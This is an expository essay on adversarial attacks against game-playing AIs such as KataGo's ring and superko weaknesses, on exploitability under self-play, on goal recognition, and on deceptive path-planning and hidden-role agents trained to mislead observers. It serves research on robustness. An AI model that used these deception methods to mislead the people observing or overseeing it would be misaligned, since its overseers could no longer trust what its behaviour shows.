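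The attacker loses to amateurs, who would have no hope against KataGo in an ordinary game. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which is a lot, but people can copy its strategy without any. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to build the ring himself. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

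Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should not win any games against these programs. People have also used the trick by hand to beat both programs and two others, Sai and FineArt.

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks this happens because the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups that branch like a tree but fails on groups that close into a loop. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post that he discussed with its author, describes his theory. The network might, for example, follow the stones outwards and add up liberties until it reaches the end of each branch. A loop has no end, so it might count the same six liberties two or three times, get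 12 or 18, and treat a group in danger of capture as safe.

The post's author objected that this couldn't fully explain the failures, since KataGo copes with simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, because the failures appear consistently when there is a large loop and not otherwise. Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with Wu's view when they compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the loop or left it open. The network's internal signals were similar up to its 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the next layer. This locates the problem but doesn't show that the network counts in the way Wu suggests.

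### Three attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. At first 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions he had set up by hand, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two of their own against attackers that could be retrained.

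| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
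| Transformer program | Ring, retrained attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

These versions of KataGo are superhuman with about 64 visits. The attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. A different attacker won the 56% against the later network, so that result doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to beat.

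The results for Wu's defence show that a modest number of examples did not teach KataGo the general idea that rings can die. It learned to handle the rings it had practised on, but the new attackers built slightly different ones. The defence did have some effect. An attacker beat the undefended network in 82% of games even when the network had a million visits, while the best attacker against the May 2024 network won 56% when that network had about a fifteenth as many.

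One new attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. Go has a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. The attacker set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then needed to capture one back, but the superko rule made the recapture illegal. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had been almost certain to be captured survived. Training this "gift" attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

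In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, one reader wondered whether the gift attack pushed the disaster beyond the depth of KataGo's search, as in the horizon effect in older chess programs. Wu replied that it didn't, because the disaster is only two or three moves away. He had found that the network's raw predictions stayed the same when he switched superko rules. The rule almost never matters in real games, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so he guessed that the network had learned to ignore it.

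Tseng and colleagues used much more adversarial training than the few tenths of a percent in Wu's defence, which may have been too little. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and went through this cycle nine times. By the end, KataGo beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time, but the ninth-round attacker, trained with 26% as much computation as KataGo, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

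They also trained a separate attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds. It used less than 5% of KataGo's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo much harder to beat when it could search, but new rings could still beat it. In those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. A larger version of the same defence might succeed, but nobody has shown that it would.

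KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups locally and then fail on large loops. To test this, the team built a new program that used a transformer, in which each point can draw on information from anywhere on the board in a single step. The program trained entirely by self-play, and with 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as just short of superhuman at that level of search.

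The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. A retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, though Tseng and colleagues say a much deeper transformer might not have it. Combining convolution with a transformer seems to help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid that recognised ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, 80% of the time, compared with 59% for a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid was also more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

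There seems to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so the current program may be better or worse defended than these figures suggest. People have beaten it since then by other means. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a calm, territorial style in the deciding game and mentions no rings. Shin had studied KataGo for months but wasn't confident he could repeat the result. Pelrine beat an older KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, which gives some idea of how much an opponent can gain from a single blind spot.

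### What self-play leaves out

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. When KataGo wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy it is playing against makes the same mistake and has no reason to attack. The ring survives, so the game doesn't expose the error. An opponent that played differently might have captured the ring early in training, when KataGo could still have learned from the loss.

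Wu adds, in comments under *Beyond the Board*, that there are an enormous number of kinds of ring fight, because they vary in the size of the loop, the liberties on each side, the state of the group inside and much else. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly and rings only rarely, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to rings. Any one attacker will probably stop searching after it finds one or two of the gaps in the network's play, because those are enough to win. This would explain why each repair worked against the attacker it was made for and failed against the next.

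There is some theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce exploitable players. Idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, but practical self-play may instead cycle between strategies that beat each other as rock, paper and scissors do. Go has a similar cycle, in which the cyclic attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the cyclic attacker. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should fade in games like Go as players improve, because better players would beat worse ones.

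Still, the case for blaming self-play rests largely on ruling out other causes. Every program that the ring has beaten also relies on deep learning, and image classifiers, which don't learn by self-play, have blind spots too. Nobody appears to have run a good test, which would be to train an equally strong Go program by some other method and then attack it just as hard.

### Training against a league

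If a program is vulnerable because it trains only against opponents like itself, one remedy is to vary its opponents. DeepMind did this in 2019 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, by training it in a league. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains how such a league works. "Main agents" train against themselves and all earlier players in the league. "Main exploiters" train only to beat the main agents, much as Wang and colleagues' attackers trained to beat KataGo. "League exploiters" look for weaknesses shared across the league. The league keeps old versions of all three so that a main agent doesn't forget how to beat a trick it met months earlier.

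AlphaStar's final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players. An early version had lost a live game that January to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who repeatedly flew a transport carrying two strong units to the edge of the program's base. Each time, the program turned its army round to deal with them, which gave him time to build a winning force. This version had trained for only about a week, and DeepMind developed the league further afterwards, so the loss is weak evidence of how exploitable the final version was. The final version's ranking is also weak evidence of this, because it averages over many opponents.

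Ding measured exploitability directly in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*. The experiments come from FightLadder, a test platform that he and colleagues released in 2024. They trained players with five methods, including a small league, then froze the best player from each and trained a new opponent against it. When both sides use the same character, an unexploitable player would lose about half its games. The new opponents won 94% of their games against the league's players and 99% against a player trained only against the game's built-in opponents, so the league's advantage was slight.

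Ding reports that people could also beat the trained players fairly consistently by crouching behind a guard and kicking low at the right moment, although the players defended sensibly when a person attacked. He gives no win rate.

These experiments show that having exploiters in a league doesn't guarantee a player that is hard to exploit. They don't show that leagues fail in general. Ding's league had four learning players on each side and trained on one server, whereas DeepMind had far more computing power. The built-in opponents also beat most of the players in Ding's comparison, so many of those players were simply weak.

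### Seven thousand games against the public

Teams of volunteers can also search for weaknesses, as they did with OpenAI's programs for *Dota 2*, a game in which teams of heroes fight to destroy each other's bases. OpenAI's first program, in 2017, played a simplified one-against-one version and beat leading professionals. When OpenAI let visitors to a tournament play against it, some won by luring the program's computer-controlled foot soldiers into chasing them around the map. With dozens of soldiers out of position, the program gradually lost its defensive towers. This tactic had evidently not come up in self-play.

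Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. It played about 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against past versions, so its opponents varied somewhat, but none were trained to find its faults. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, and OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days. By OpenAI's count, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

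Those wins weren't evenly spread. One team reportedly won ten games in a row. If that is accurate, chance is a very poor explanation, because a team with a 0.6% chance of winning each game would very rarely win even three in a row. Players' accounts suggest that the winning teams often avoided direct fights, where the program excelled, and threatened several parts of the map at once so that its heroes kept running back to defend. No systematic study seems to have checked this, and some of the program's 42 losses must have been ordinary bad games.

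The public had only a few days to play against the program, which didn't learn during that time, and most teams played just a game or two. A 99.4% win rate under those conditions is impressive, but it is an average, and even a very exploitable program could have achieved it.

### Is this deception?

Wang and colleagues write that their attackers "trick" KataGo. Deceiving someone ordinarily means deliberately giving them a false belief, and it isn't obvious that the attackers act deliberately or that KataGo has beliefs.

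When KataGo searches, it fills in the opponent's moves from its own policy, as if it were playing itself. It has no beliefs about what its opponent is planning, so it can't represent an opponent that detects a danger to the ring that KataGo has missed. It does estimate who is winning, and the attacker's moves make that estimate badly wrong. By the standard of U.S. joint doctrine, which is based on what the adversary does, the attack is a successful deception because it gets KataGo to leave the ring undefended.

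The attack is an odd example of misdirection because both players can see every stone. The attacker also does surround the ring and carries its plan through to the end, so the attack isn't a feint.

The attacker also need not intend to mislead. It was trained to win, and its search predicts KataGo's moves without modeling how KataGo's network evaluates the position. Pelrine, by contrast, knew that KataGo would misjudge the ring and relied on it. The same moves might therefore count as deception when a person plays them and as something less when a program does. "Deceived" seems too strong a word for the simulated runner in either case. Its network turns readings into joint movements, and nobody has identified anything in it that amounts to a conclusion about the blocker.

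The word can also mislead people designing a defence, who may think KataGo needs to become suspicious and have some model of its opponent's intentions. A human amateur can save the ring without knowing the attacker's intentions, because he can see that it is running out of liberties.

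## Inferring a person's goal from what they do

A guard who watches two doors but has time to reach only one needs to know which one a visitor is heading for before the visitor gets there. Similarly, a self-driving car approaching someone at the kerb has to predict whether they will step into the road. By contrast, the danger to KataGo's ring of stones was visible on the board.

Goal recognition means inferring from an agent's actions which of several goals it is probably pursuing. Early programs compared the actions with a library of hand-written plans, so they couldn't recognise a plan missing from it. Later programs reverse the process of planning. A planning program searches for the most efficient way to achieve a given goal, so these programs search for the goal that the observed actions would achieve efficiently.

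Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other in a similar way. They based their model on a "principle of rationality", the expectation that people plan more or less efficiently to get what they want, given what they believe. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to do the calculation with ordinary planning software. For each possible goal, the software finds the most efficient plan that includes all the observed actions and the most efficient plan that leaves out at least one of them. If the first plan is at least nearly as efficient as the second, the goal is likely.

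The calculation in its simplest form is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × extra cost)

P(goal) is the goal's probability before the observer sees any actions. The extra cost is how much more the actions cost than the least costly way of reaching that goal, and β is how efficient the observer expects people to be. If β is 0, the observer learns nothing from the actions, while if it is large, one wasted step nearly rules a goal out. Ramírez and Geffner use a slightly different curve, but it ranks the goals in the same order.

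### Two doors

Suppose a visitor is equally likely to want door A or door B, and β is 1. So far he has wasted no steps if he is going to A, and four if he is going to B. The score is 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5 for A and 0.5 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.009 for B. The observer therefore gives A a probability of 0.5/0.509, or 98%.

Now suppose that 20% of visitors imitate the path to the door they don't want. A path towards A could come from a sincere visitor who wants A or from an imitator who wants B. Since e⁻⁴ is about 0.018, the relative chances of seeing this path are:

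- if he wants A, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.804
- if he wants B, 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.215

The probability of A is now 0.804/(0.804 + 0.215), or 79%. The table shows this probability for other shares of imitators, and for a longer path that would waste ten steps if he wanted B.

| Visitors who imitate | Probability of A after 4 wasted steps | After 10 wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | over 99.9% |
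| 20% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 21% | 20% |

The longer path makes a trusting observer almost certain of the person's goal. An observer who assumes that 20% of people are imitators can't become more than 80% certain, because a good imitator would have walked the extra steps too. If half are imitators, the path gives no information about the goal. If more than half are, the path is evidence for the other door, so people who nearly always feint are as easy to read as people who never do.

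The arithmetic behind the 98% was correct, but it was based on the false assumption that the visitor was moving efficiently towards the door he wanted, without trying to mislead anyone.

Even 79% accuracy may overstate how useful the path is to a guard. If the imitators are all thieves and everyone else is honest, a guard who judges visitors by their path will misjudge every thief while being right about four visitors in five.

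Some researchers have relaxed the assumption that people act efficiently but still assume that they act sincerely. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a model that allows for people who plan badly or slip up, such as someone who locks himself out of his house. That would help a guard with a visitor who has taken a wrong turning, but not with an imitator, who hasn't made a mistake. In *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered examine the assumptions behind goal recognition, including whether the agent knows that someone is watching and whether it is cooperative or adversarial.

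Efficiency isn't always the best guide to a person's goal, even when the person is honest. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* cites experiments in which people often recognised a goal quickly from very inefficient movement and more slowly from optimal movement. One possible reason is that a person who swings wide towards A makes it especially clear that he isn't going to B, though the same exaggerated movement would also work well as a feint by someone who was.

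### Hiding a destination

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) inverts goal recognition to plan routes that defeat it. In the paper's example, a convoy is taking a VIP to one of five places, and an observer will send an assassin once she knows which. The paper builds on Bell and Whaley's division of deception into simulation (showing the false) and dissimulation (hiding the real). The convoy can simulate by making a false destination look more likely than the real one, so that the assassin goes to the wrong place. If it dissimulates instead, it keeps the real destination from standing out, so the observer has to guess and may guess right.

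Masters and Sardina call a step deceptive if at least one false destination looks as likely as the real one. After the last deceptive point, the real destination stays ahead for the rest of the route. How close to the destination that point can be depends on the map. Let a be the shortest distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to a decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. A walker on the line between the goals, at distance r from the real one, has made equal progress towards both when

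a − r = b − (c − r), which gives r = (a + c − b)/2

If both doors are 20 steps from the entrance and 16 steps apart, r is 8, so the visitor can't hide his destination during the last eight steps. If the decoy is 30 steps from the entrance and still 16 from the real door, r falls to 3. A guard who needs five steps' warning would reach the right door in time in the first case but not in the second. If the real door lies directly on the way to the decoy, r is 0, and the visitor can reach it while the decoy still looks as likely as the real door.

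The formula assumes an observer whose estimate depends only on where the walker started and where he is now. Such a program can calculate its estimates for the whole map in advance, but it ignores the route. If the walker goes up to the decoy door and then straight past it, a human guard will realise at once that he doesn't want it, but the program will keep rating the decoy as the more likely goal until he passes the last deceptive point.

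Masters and Sardina compared several kinds of route on 50 problems, each set on a computer-game map with three false goals. The observer was a program that used Ramírez and Geffner's method. In the table, the "limit" is the distance from the real goal within which no route can deceive this observer.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive halfway to the limit | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
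| Shortest | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| By way of the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the last deceptive point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| Same, but avoiding every step that would reveal the goal | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Visiting the decoy first made the route 74% longer than the shortest one. The route in the last row deceived the program just as reliably but was only 15% longer than the shortest. Even the shortest routes were often deceptive halfway along, presumably because efficient routes to different places can overlap.

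The same ideas apply to plans that don't involve movement. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, describe general ways to hide a plan's goal, though they note that most research has dealt with paths and motion.

A defender can also alter a building's layout so that people reveal their goals sooner, as in work by Keren, Gal and Karpas that Masters and Sardina discuss. For example, a barrier near the entrance can separate the routes to two doors. This works on sincere visitors, but a deceiver may benefit from the barrier because he can start signalling the wrong door earlier.

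### An observer that notices wasted effort

People trying to hide where they are going usually take inefficient routes. Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006) asked people to draw a path as if they were under surveillance, and the people typically drew a spiral or a zigzag. Masters and Sardina (2019) cite that experiment in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* and propose an observer that treats inefficiency itself as a cue.

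They found that Ramírez and Geffner's formula handles wasted effort badly. In one example, a walker heads efficiently towards the first of three goals, then repeatedly circles back to the same spot. With β at 0.1, the formula gives that goal a probability of 42% on his first visit to the spot and 48% on his tenth, although the circling is no evidence of where he is going. On a zigzag path, with β at 1, it gives one goal a probability of 98% and, a little later, a different goal more than 99%.

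Their solution is to lower β when the behaviour makes little sense for any goal. For each goal, the program divides the cost of the cheapest route there from the start by the cost of the cheapest such route that includes everything the walker has done so far. A perfectly efficient walker scores 1 for at least one goal. The program uses the highest score, squared in their examples, as β.

Suppose each door in the earlier example is 20 steps from the entrance, and the visitor's wandering has wasted 20 steps if he wants A and 24 if he wants B. His shortest possible total is 40 steps, so the highest score is 20/40, or 0.5, and β becomes 0.25. The four-step difference now makes B e⁻¹, or 0.37, times as likely as A, instead of 0.018 times. The probability of A is therefore 73%, compared with 98% under a fixed β of 1. In the circling example, the probability given by the new formula starts at 98%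 and falls to 34% by the tenth visit, close to an even split between the three goals.

This makes the program harder to mislead by wandering, but it doesn't help while a feint is in progress. A visitor who walks straight towards A is behaving rationally for someone who wants A, so β stays at 1 whatever he really wants. The program also reacts little to a deceiver who takes only a short detour, since a route 15% longer than the shortest would lower β only to about 0.75.

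Masters and Sardina suggest that the program could flag possible deception when its confidence drops below some level. It would also flag a drunk or a lost tourist. Whether a detour looks innocent or suspicious depends on what the observer expects of visitors to that building. They demonstrated the formula on example paths and didn't test it against people trying to deceive it.

### How people judge deceptive paths

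A route that fools a goal-recognition program may not fool a person, so Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, tested their deceptive routes on people recruited online. In the first of two studies, 320 people each saw part of one path across a small grid and guessed which of two goals it was heading for. The researchers' deceptive route, which veered towards the false goal, led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route did. Going to the false goal first, as in Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, also worked well.

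The second study had 240 participants and four possible goals. This time the simplest strategy failed, because it chose the false goal nearest to the real one and its route was the same as the shortest one. Savas and colleagues' method fooled significantly more people, because it calculated what an observer would infer at each point instead of following a rule about which false goal to visit.

Their method also accounts for how efficiently the observer expects the walker to move. When the observer expects almost random movement, no route will mislead it, so the program chooses the shortest one. An observer could therefore avoid being fooled by drawing no conclusions from movement, but then it would learn nothing from watching.

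Deception also takes time. Savas and colleagues used real traffic data to plan a car's route across Manhattan, requiring an 80% probability of arriving by a deadline. With 40 minutes available, the car headed towards a false goal before turning to the real one. With 30 minutes, it had no time to spare and drove straight to the real goal. A guard can therefore learn more from visitors' movements by making them hurry, perhaps by closing the doors at a fixed time.

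In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) warned their 69 online participants that the agent might try to hide its destination, which Savas and colleagues don't report doing. Each participant saw 38 partial paths, cut off a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way along. Some paths were honest, and the others came from two deceptive methods. The first kept several destinations plausible, and the second mixed progress with apparently pointless movement. The second was more deceptive, but its routes were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest ones.

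The people were less accurate overall, even on honest paths, than a goal-recognition program that made no allowance for deception. A quarter of the way along the path, their guesses were close to random. Early on, they tended to favour a wrong destination even when the agent was walking honestly, which the program on average did not. The deceptive paths still misled them three-quarters of the way along, when the program on average no longer favoured a false destination.

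Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning led people to see feints that weren't there. That is plausible, but they had no unwarned group for comparison. They also point out that calculating the shortest route is easier for a program than for a person, which could explain some of the gap. The participants received $4 however well they did, so a guard with more at stake might have tried harder. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that warning observers to expect deception protects them much, since suspicion can lead them to misjudge honest people.

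People learn from repetition. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa found that a robot arm's deceptive movements fooled people the first time but not when the arm repeated them, according to *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2021).

Ayub and colleagues' simulated robot varied its strategy to stay unpredictable. It could veer towards the wrong target, swing between the two, stay midway between them or go honestly to the right one, and it sometimes added a late move towards the other target. The honest path was meant to fool people who had learned to expect a trick. After using a strategy, the robot was less likely to use it again soon.

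Thirty students watched this robot for 20 rounds and moved a slider towards the target they expected. An error of 0 meant the slider was at the right target throughout. The average error was 0.57 in the first round and 0.50 in the last, which is what the students would have scored by leaving the slider in the middle. Another 30 students faced a robot that chose its strategies purely at random, and their errors fell after the first few rounds.

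Ayub and colleagues attribute the difference to the random robot sometimes repeating itself by chance. But their own robot avoided repeats, which is also a pattern. A program that kept count of the strategies could predict which were likely to come next, even if the students didn't notice.

### Hidden roles

In some games, players hide which side they are on. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game with four blue players, one red and one green. The blue players try to drag a general to safety, which takes at least two of them. The red player tries to find and kill the general, and the green player harvests trees. Only red can see the other players' roles, so blue players must judge whom to trust by how others behave.

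The researchers trained some red players with a bonus for misleading others about their role. If a red player would make a certain move 60% of the time, and an onlooker who didn't know the player's role would expect it 30% of the time, seeing the move doubles the probability that the player is red, so the player gets a penalty. If red players would make the move only 10% of the time and the onlooker still expected it 30% of the time, seeing it would cut that probability to a third of its previous value, so the player would get a bonus. To calculate this, the program has to estimate what the onlooker thinks a red player would do.

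By the end of training, blue players gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.707 when facing ordinary red players and 0.617 when facing red players trained to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues say that a blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would average 0.659, so blue players facing the deceivers did worse than if they had ignored everything they saw.

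The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 95% confidence interval around 0.617, about 0.54 to 0.70, includes 0.659, and the researchers trained only four sets of players under each condition. The 0.659 is also hard to reproduce. A blue player who knows its own role and assigns roles to the other five according to how many players hold each role would average about 0.45 by the paper's averaging method, unless removing a player from some training games changes the figure. If 0.45 is the right comparison, the deceived players still learned something useful from what they saw.

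The deception improved red's results only slightly. On a scale from −10 for a loss to 10 for a win, red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2, and blue eventually did as well as it had against ordinary opponents. Red players who received no bonus didn't learn to deceive, either because deception helped little in this game or because it was too hard to discover.

### I think that you think

Once the observer knows about feints, the visitor can plan around that knowledge, and the observer can then allow for the visitor's plan. Economists model this back-and-forth with level-k reasoning, in which a player at each level chooses the best response to a player one level below.

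In the two-door example, an observer at level 0 trusts the path. A visitor at level 1 knows this, so he feints towards A and goes to B. An observer at level 2 expects the feint and guards B when the path leads to A. A visitor at level 3 therefore walks straight to A. An observer at level 4 expects that and guards A, as the level 0 observer would.

Reasoning more deeply is therefore not always better. The best level is one above the opponent's, so a level 2 observer facing an honest visitor will guard the wrong door. In practice the observer doesn't know the visitor's level and has to estimate how common each level is. The 20% of imitators in the earlier calculation were in effect level 1 visitors in an otherwise sincere population.

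People don't usually take this kind of reasoning far. In an experiment published in 1995, Rosemarie Nagel asked groups to choose numbers from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone else chooses at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone else works that out, the best choice is 22, and with unlimited reasoning it is 0. Most people's first choices fitted one or two steps of this reasoning better than three or more.

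In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP, which applies the same kind of reasoning to situations that unfold over time. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see everything it needs to know. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates those probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the best expected long-run result. In the interactive version, the state of the world also includes another agent's beliefs and how that agent chooses its actions. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent.

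The computation required rises quickly with the depth of reasoning. If the observer considers M possible models of the other agent at each level, reasoning to depth l means solving roughly M^l ordinary POMDPs, each of which can be hard on its own. With ten models, two levels require about 100 solutions and five levels about 100,000.

Adding levels of reasoning about an opponent's beliefs also brings diminishing returns. Aitchison and colleagues stopped at second-order reasoning, in which red estimates what blue believes about red. They cite simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in which agents capable of first- and second-order reasoning beat opponents who reasoned less deeply, but further levels brought little benefit. A third level would also help mainly against opponents who use the second, and Nagel's results suggest that many people don't.

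Stopping early is riskier against an opponent who can practise. If a guard always reasons to level 2, a visitor who discovers this can fool the guard by walking straight to the door he wants. An observer facing such opponents may do better by varying its response than by adding levels.

### Reading a sidestep

Most people have little practice guessing a destination on a grid, so the task may underestimate how well they can read feints. Athletes have far more practice at reading them. Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006) showed skilled and novice rugby players videos of runners changing direction, sometimes after a deceptive movement, and asked which way each runner would go. The deceptive movements misled the novices but not the skilled players. Both groups were more confident when the runner feinted, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the feint had fooled them.

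The skilled players may have done better by relying on cues that are harder to fake. They seem unlikely to have reasoned through more levels of what the runner thought they thought, since a tackler has only a fraction of a second to react. A runner can easily turn his head or shoulders either way, but he can't run to the right without shifting his weight and pushing off in that direction. The closer he is to changing direction, the less he can pretend, much as Masters and Sardina's convoy has no deceptive steps left near its destination.

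## Strategies that make bluffing unprofitable

A visitor can fool a guard who trusts their path by feinting toward the wrong door, or fool a guard who expects feints by walking straight to the right one. In some contests, an observer can avoid this by choosing a response against which lying works no better than honesty, which game theorists call an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it guarantees the value of the game against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. Programs that seem to come close to such strategies have beaten the best people at bluffing games, and they are the strongest evidence that machines don't have to be easy to fool.

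### One bet, one call

Suppose a pot holds 1 unit of money. One player, the bettor, has a hand that is equally likely to win or lose, and only he knows which. He can check, which means betting nothing, and the better hand takes the pot. Or he can bet 1 unit. The other player, the caller, must then either fold and give up the pot, or call by paying 1 unit to see the cards. A bet with a losing hand is a bluff.

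A bluff risks 1 to win the 1 in the pot. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff earns on average

(1 − c) × 1 − c × 1 = 1 − 2c

This is zero when c is ½. If the caller calls less often than that, the bettor profits from every bluff. If she calls more often, he does better by betting only his winning hands.

A call risks 1 to win 2, the pot plus the bet. If a share b of the bets are bluffs, a call earns on average

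b × 2 − (1 − b) × 1 = 3b − 1

This is zero when b is ⅓. The bettor should therefore bet all his winning hands and bluff with half his losing ones, so that one bet in three is a bluff. She can profit by calling every bet if he bluffs more often than that, or by folding every time if he bluffs less often.

The table shows the bettor's average winnings per hand, if he bets all his winning hands.

| How often the caller calls | He never bluffs | He bluffs with half his losing hands | He bluffs with all of them |
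|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A caller who decides each hand by tossing a coin concedes 0.75 a hand, no matter how often the bettor bluffs. The bettor can't do better by checking his winning hands, because checking one earns him 1 and betting it earns 1.5 on average. The caller doesn't need to read his face or know his past hands. If she watched for a trembling hand, he could fake one. She can safely tell him her rule as long as he can't see the coin.

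The right calling frequency depends on what a bluff costs. For a bet of size B into a pot of 1, the same algebra gives a frequency of 1/(1 + B), which is two bets in three when B is ½ and 99% when B is 0.01. Spoof orders like Michael Coscia's cost almost nothing to place, which is another reason other trading programs found them so hard to deal with.

### Learning from regret

Real poker has far too many connected decisions to solve with a few lines of algebra. The usual way to find an equilibrium is regret minimisation. A program plays against a copy of itself and, for each decision, keeps a running total of how much more each alternative would have earned. It then chooses the alternatives with the largest totals more often.

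Suppose a copy playing the caller has called ten bets, two of which were bluffs. It won 2 on each bluff and lost 1 on each of the other eight bets, for a total of −4, whereas folding every time would have scored 0. Its regret for not folding is therefore 4, so it starts to fold. Bluffing becomes profitable, the other copy bluffs more, and the caller's regret for not calling begins to grow. The two strategies may keep shifting indefinitely, but their average approaches the equilibrium, in which one bet in three is a bluff and the caller calls half the bets.

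In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used this approach to nearly solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that their strategy would lose about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand to the best possible opponent, which is so little that a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one.

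Players of no-limit poker can bet any amount, which makes the game too large for that calculation. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. The professionals compared notes in the evenings to look for weaknesses, and overnight the program computed better replies to the bet sizes they had used against it.

Programs can also minimise regret during a game. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, a version in which players see only part of the board. The paper shows two positions connected by nine levels of "I think that you think" reasoning. Obscuro avoids following such chains by discarding a position once it knows that its opponent knows that it knows the position isn't the real one. This can discard relevant positions, so the method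 is not always sound in theory, but Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. It randomises among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe.

### Forty hidden pieces

In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and then take turns moving one. Each can see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an opposing piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and at least one of the pieces comes off the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. A player can bluff by advancing a weak piece as though it were a strong one.

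A player in Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 different hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. The most successful poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which made them useless for Stratego. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that avoids this problem.

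Its policy has two networks, one that arranges the pieces and one that moves them. Both learned entirely by self-play, over 163 million games. To keep self-play from cycling between strategies, Sokota and colleagues used regularisation, a penalty that discourages the policy from becoming too predictable. They started with a strong penalty and large adjustments to the networks, then gradually reduced both. When they reduced the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then settled into narrow patterns of play that were often easy to exploit.

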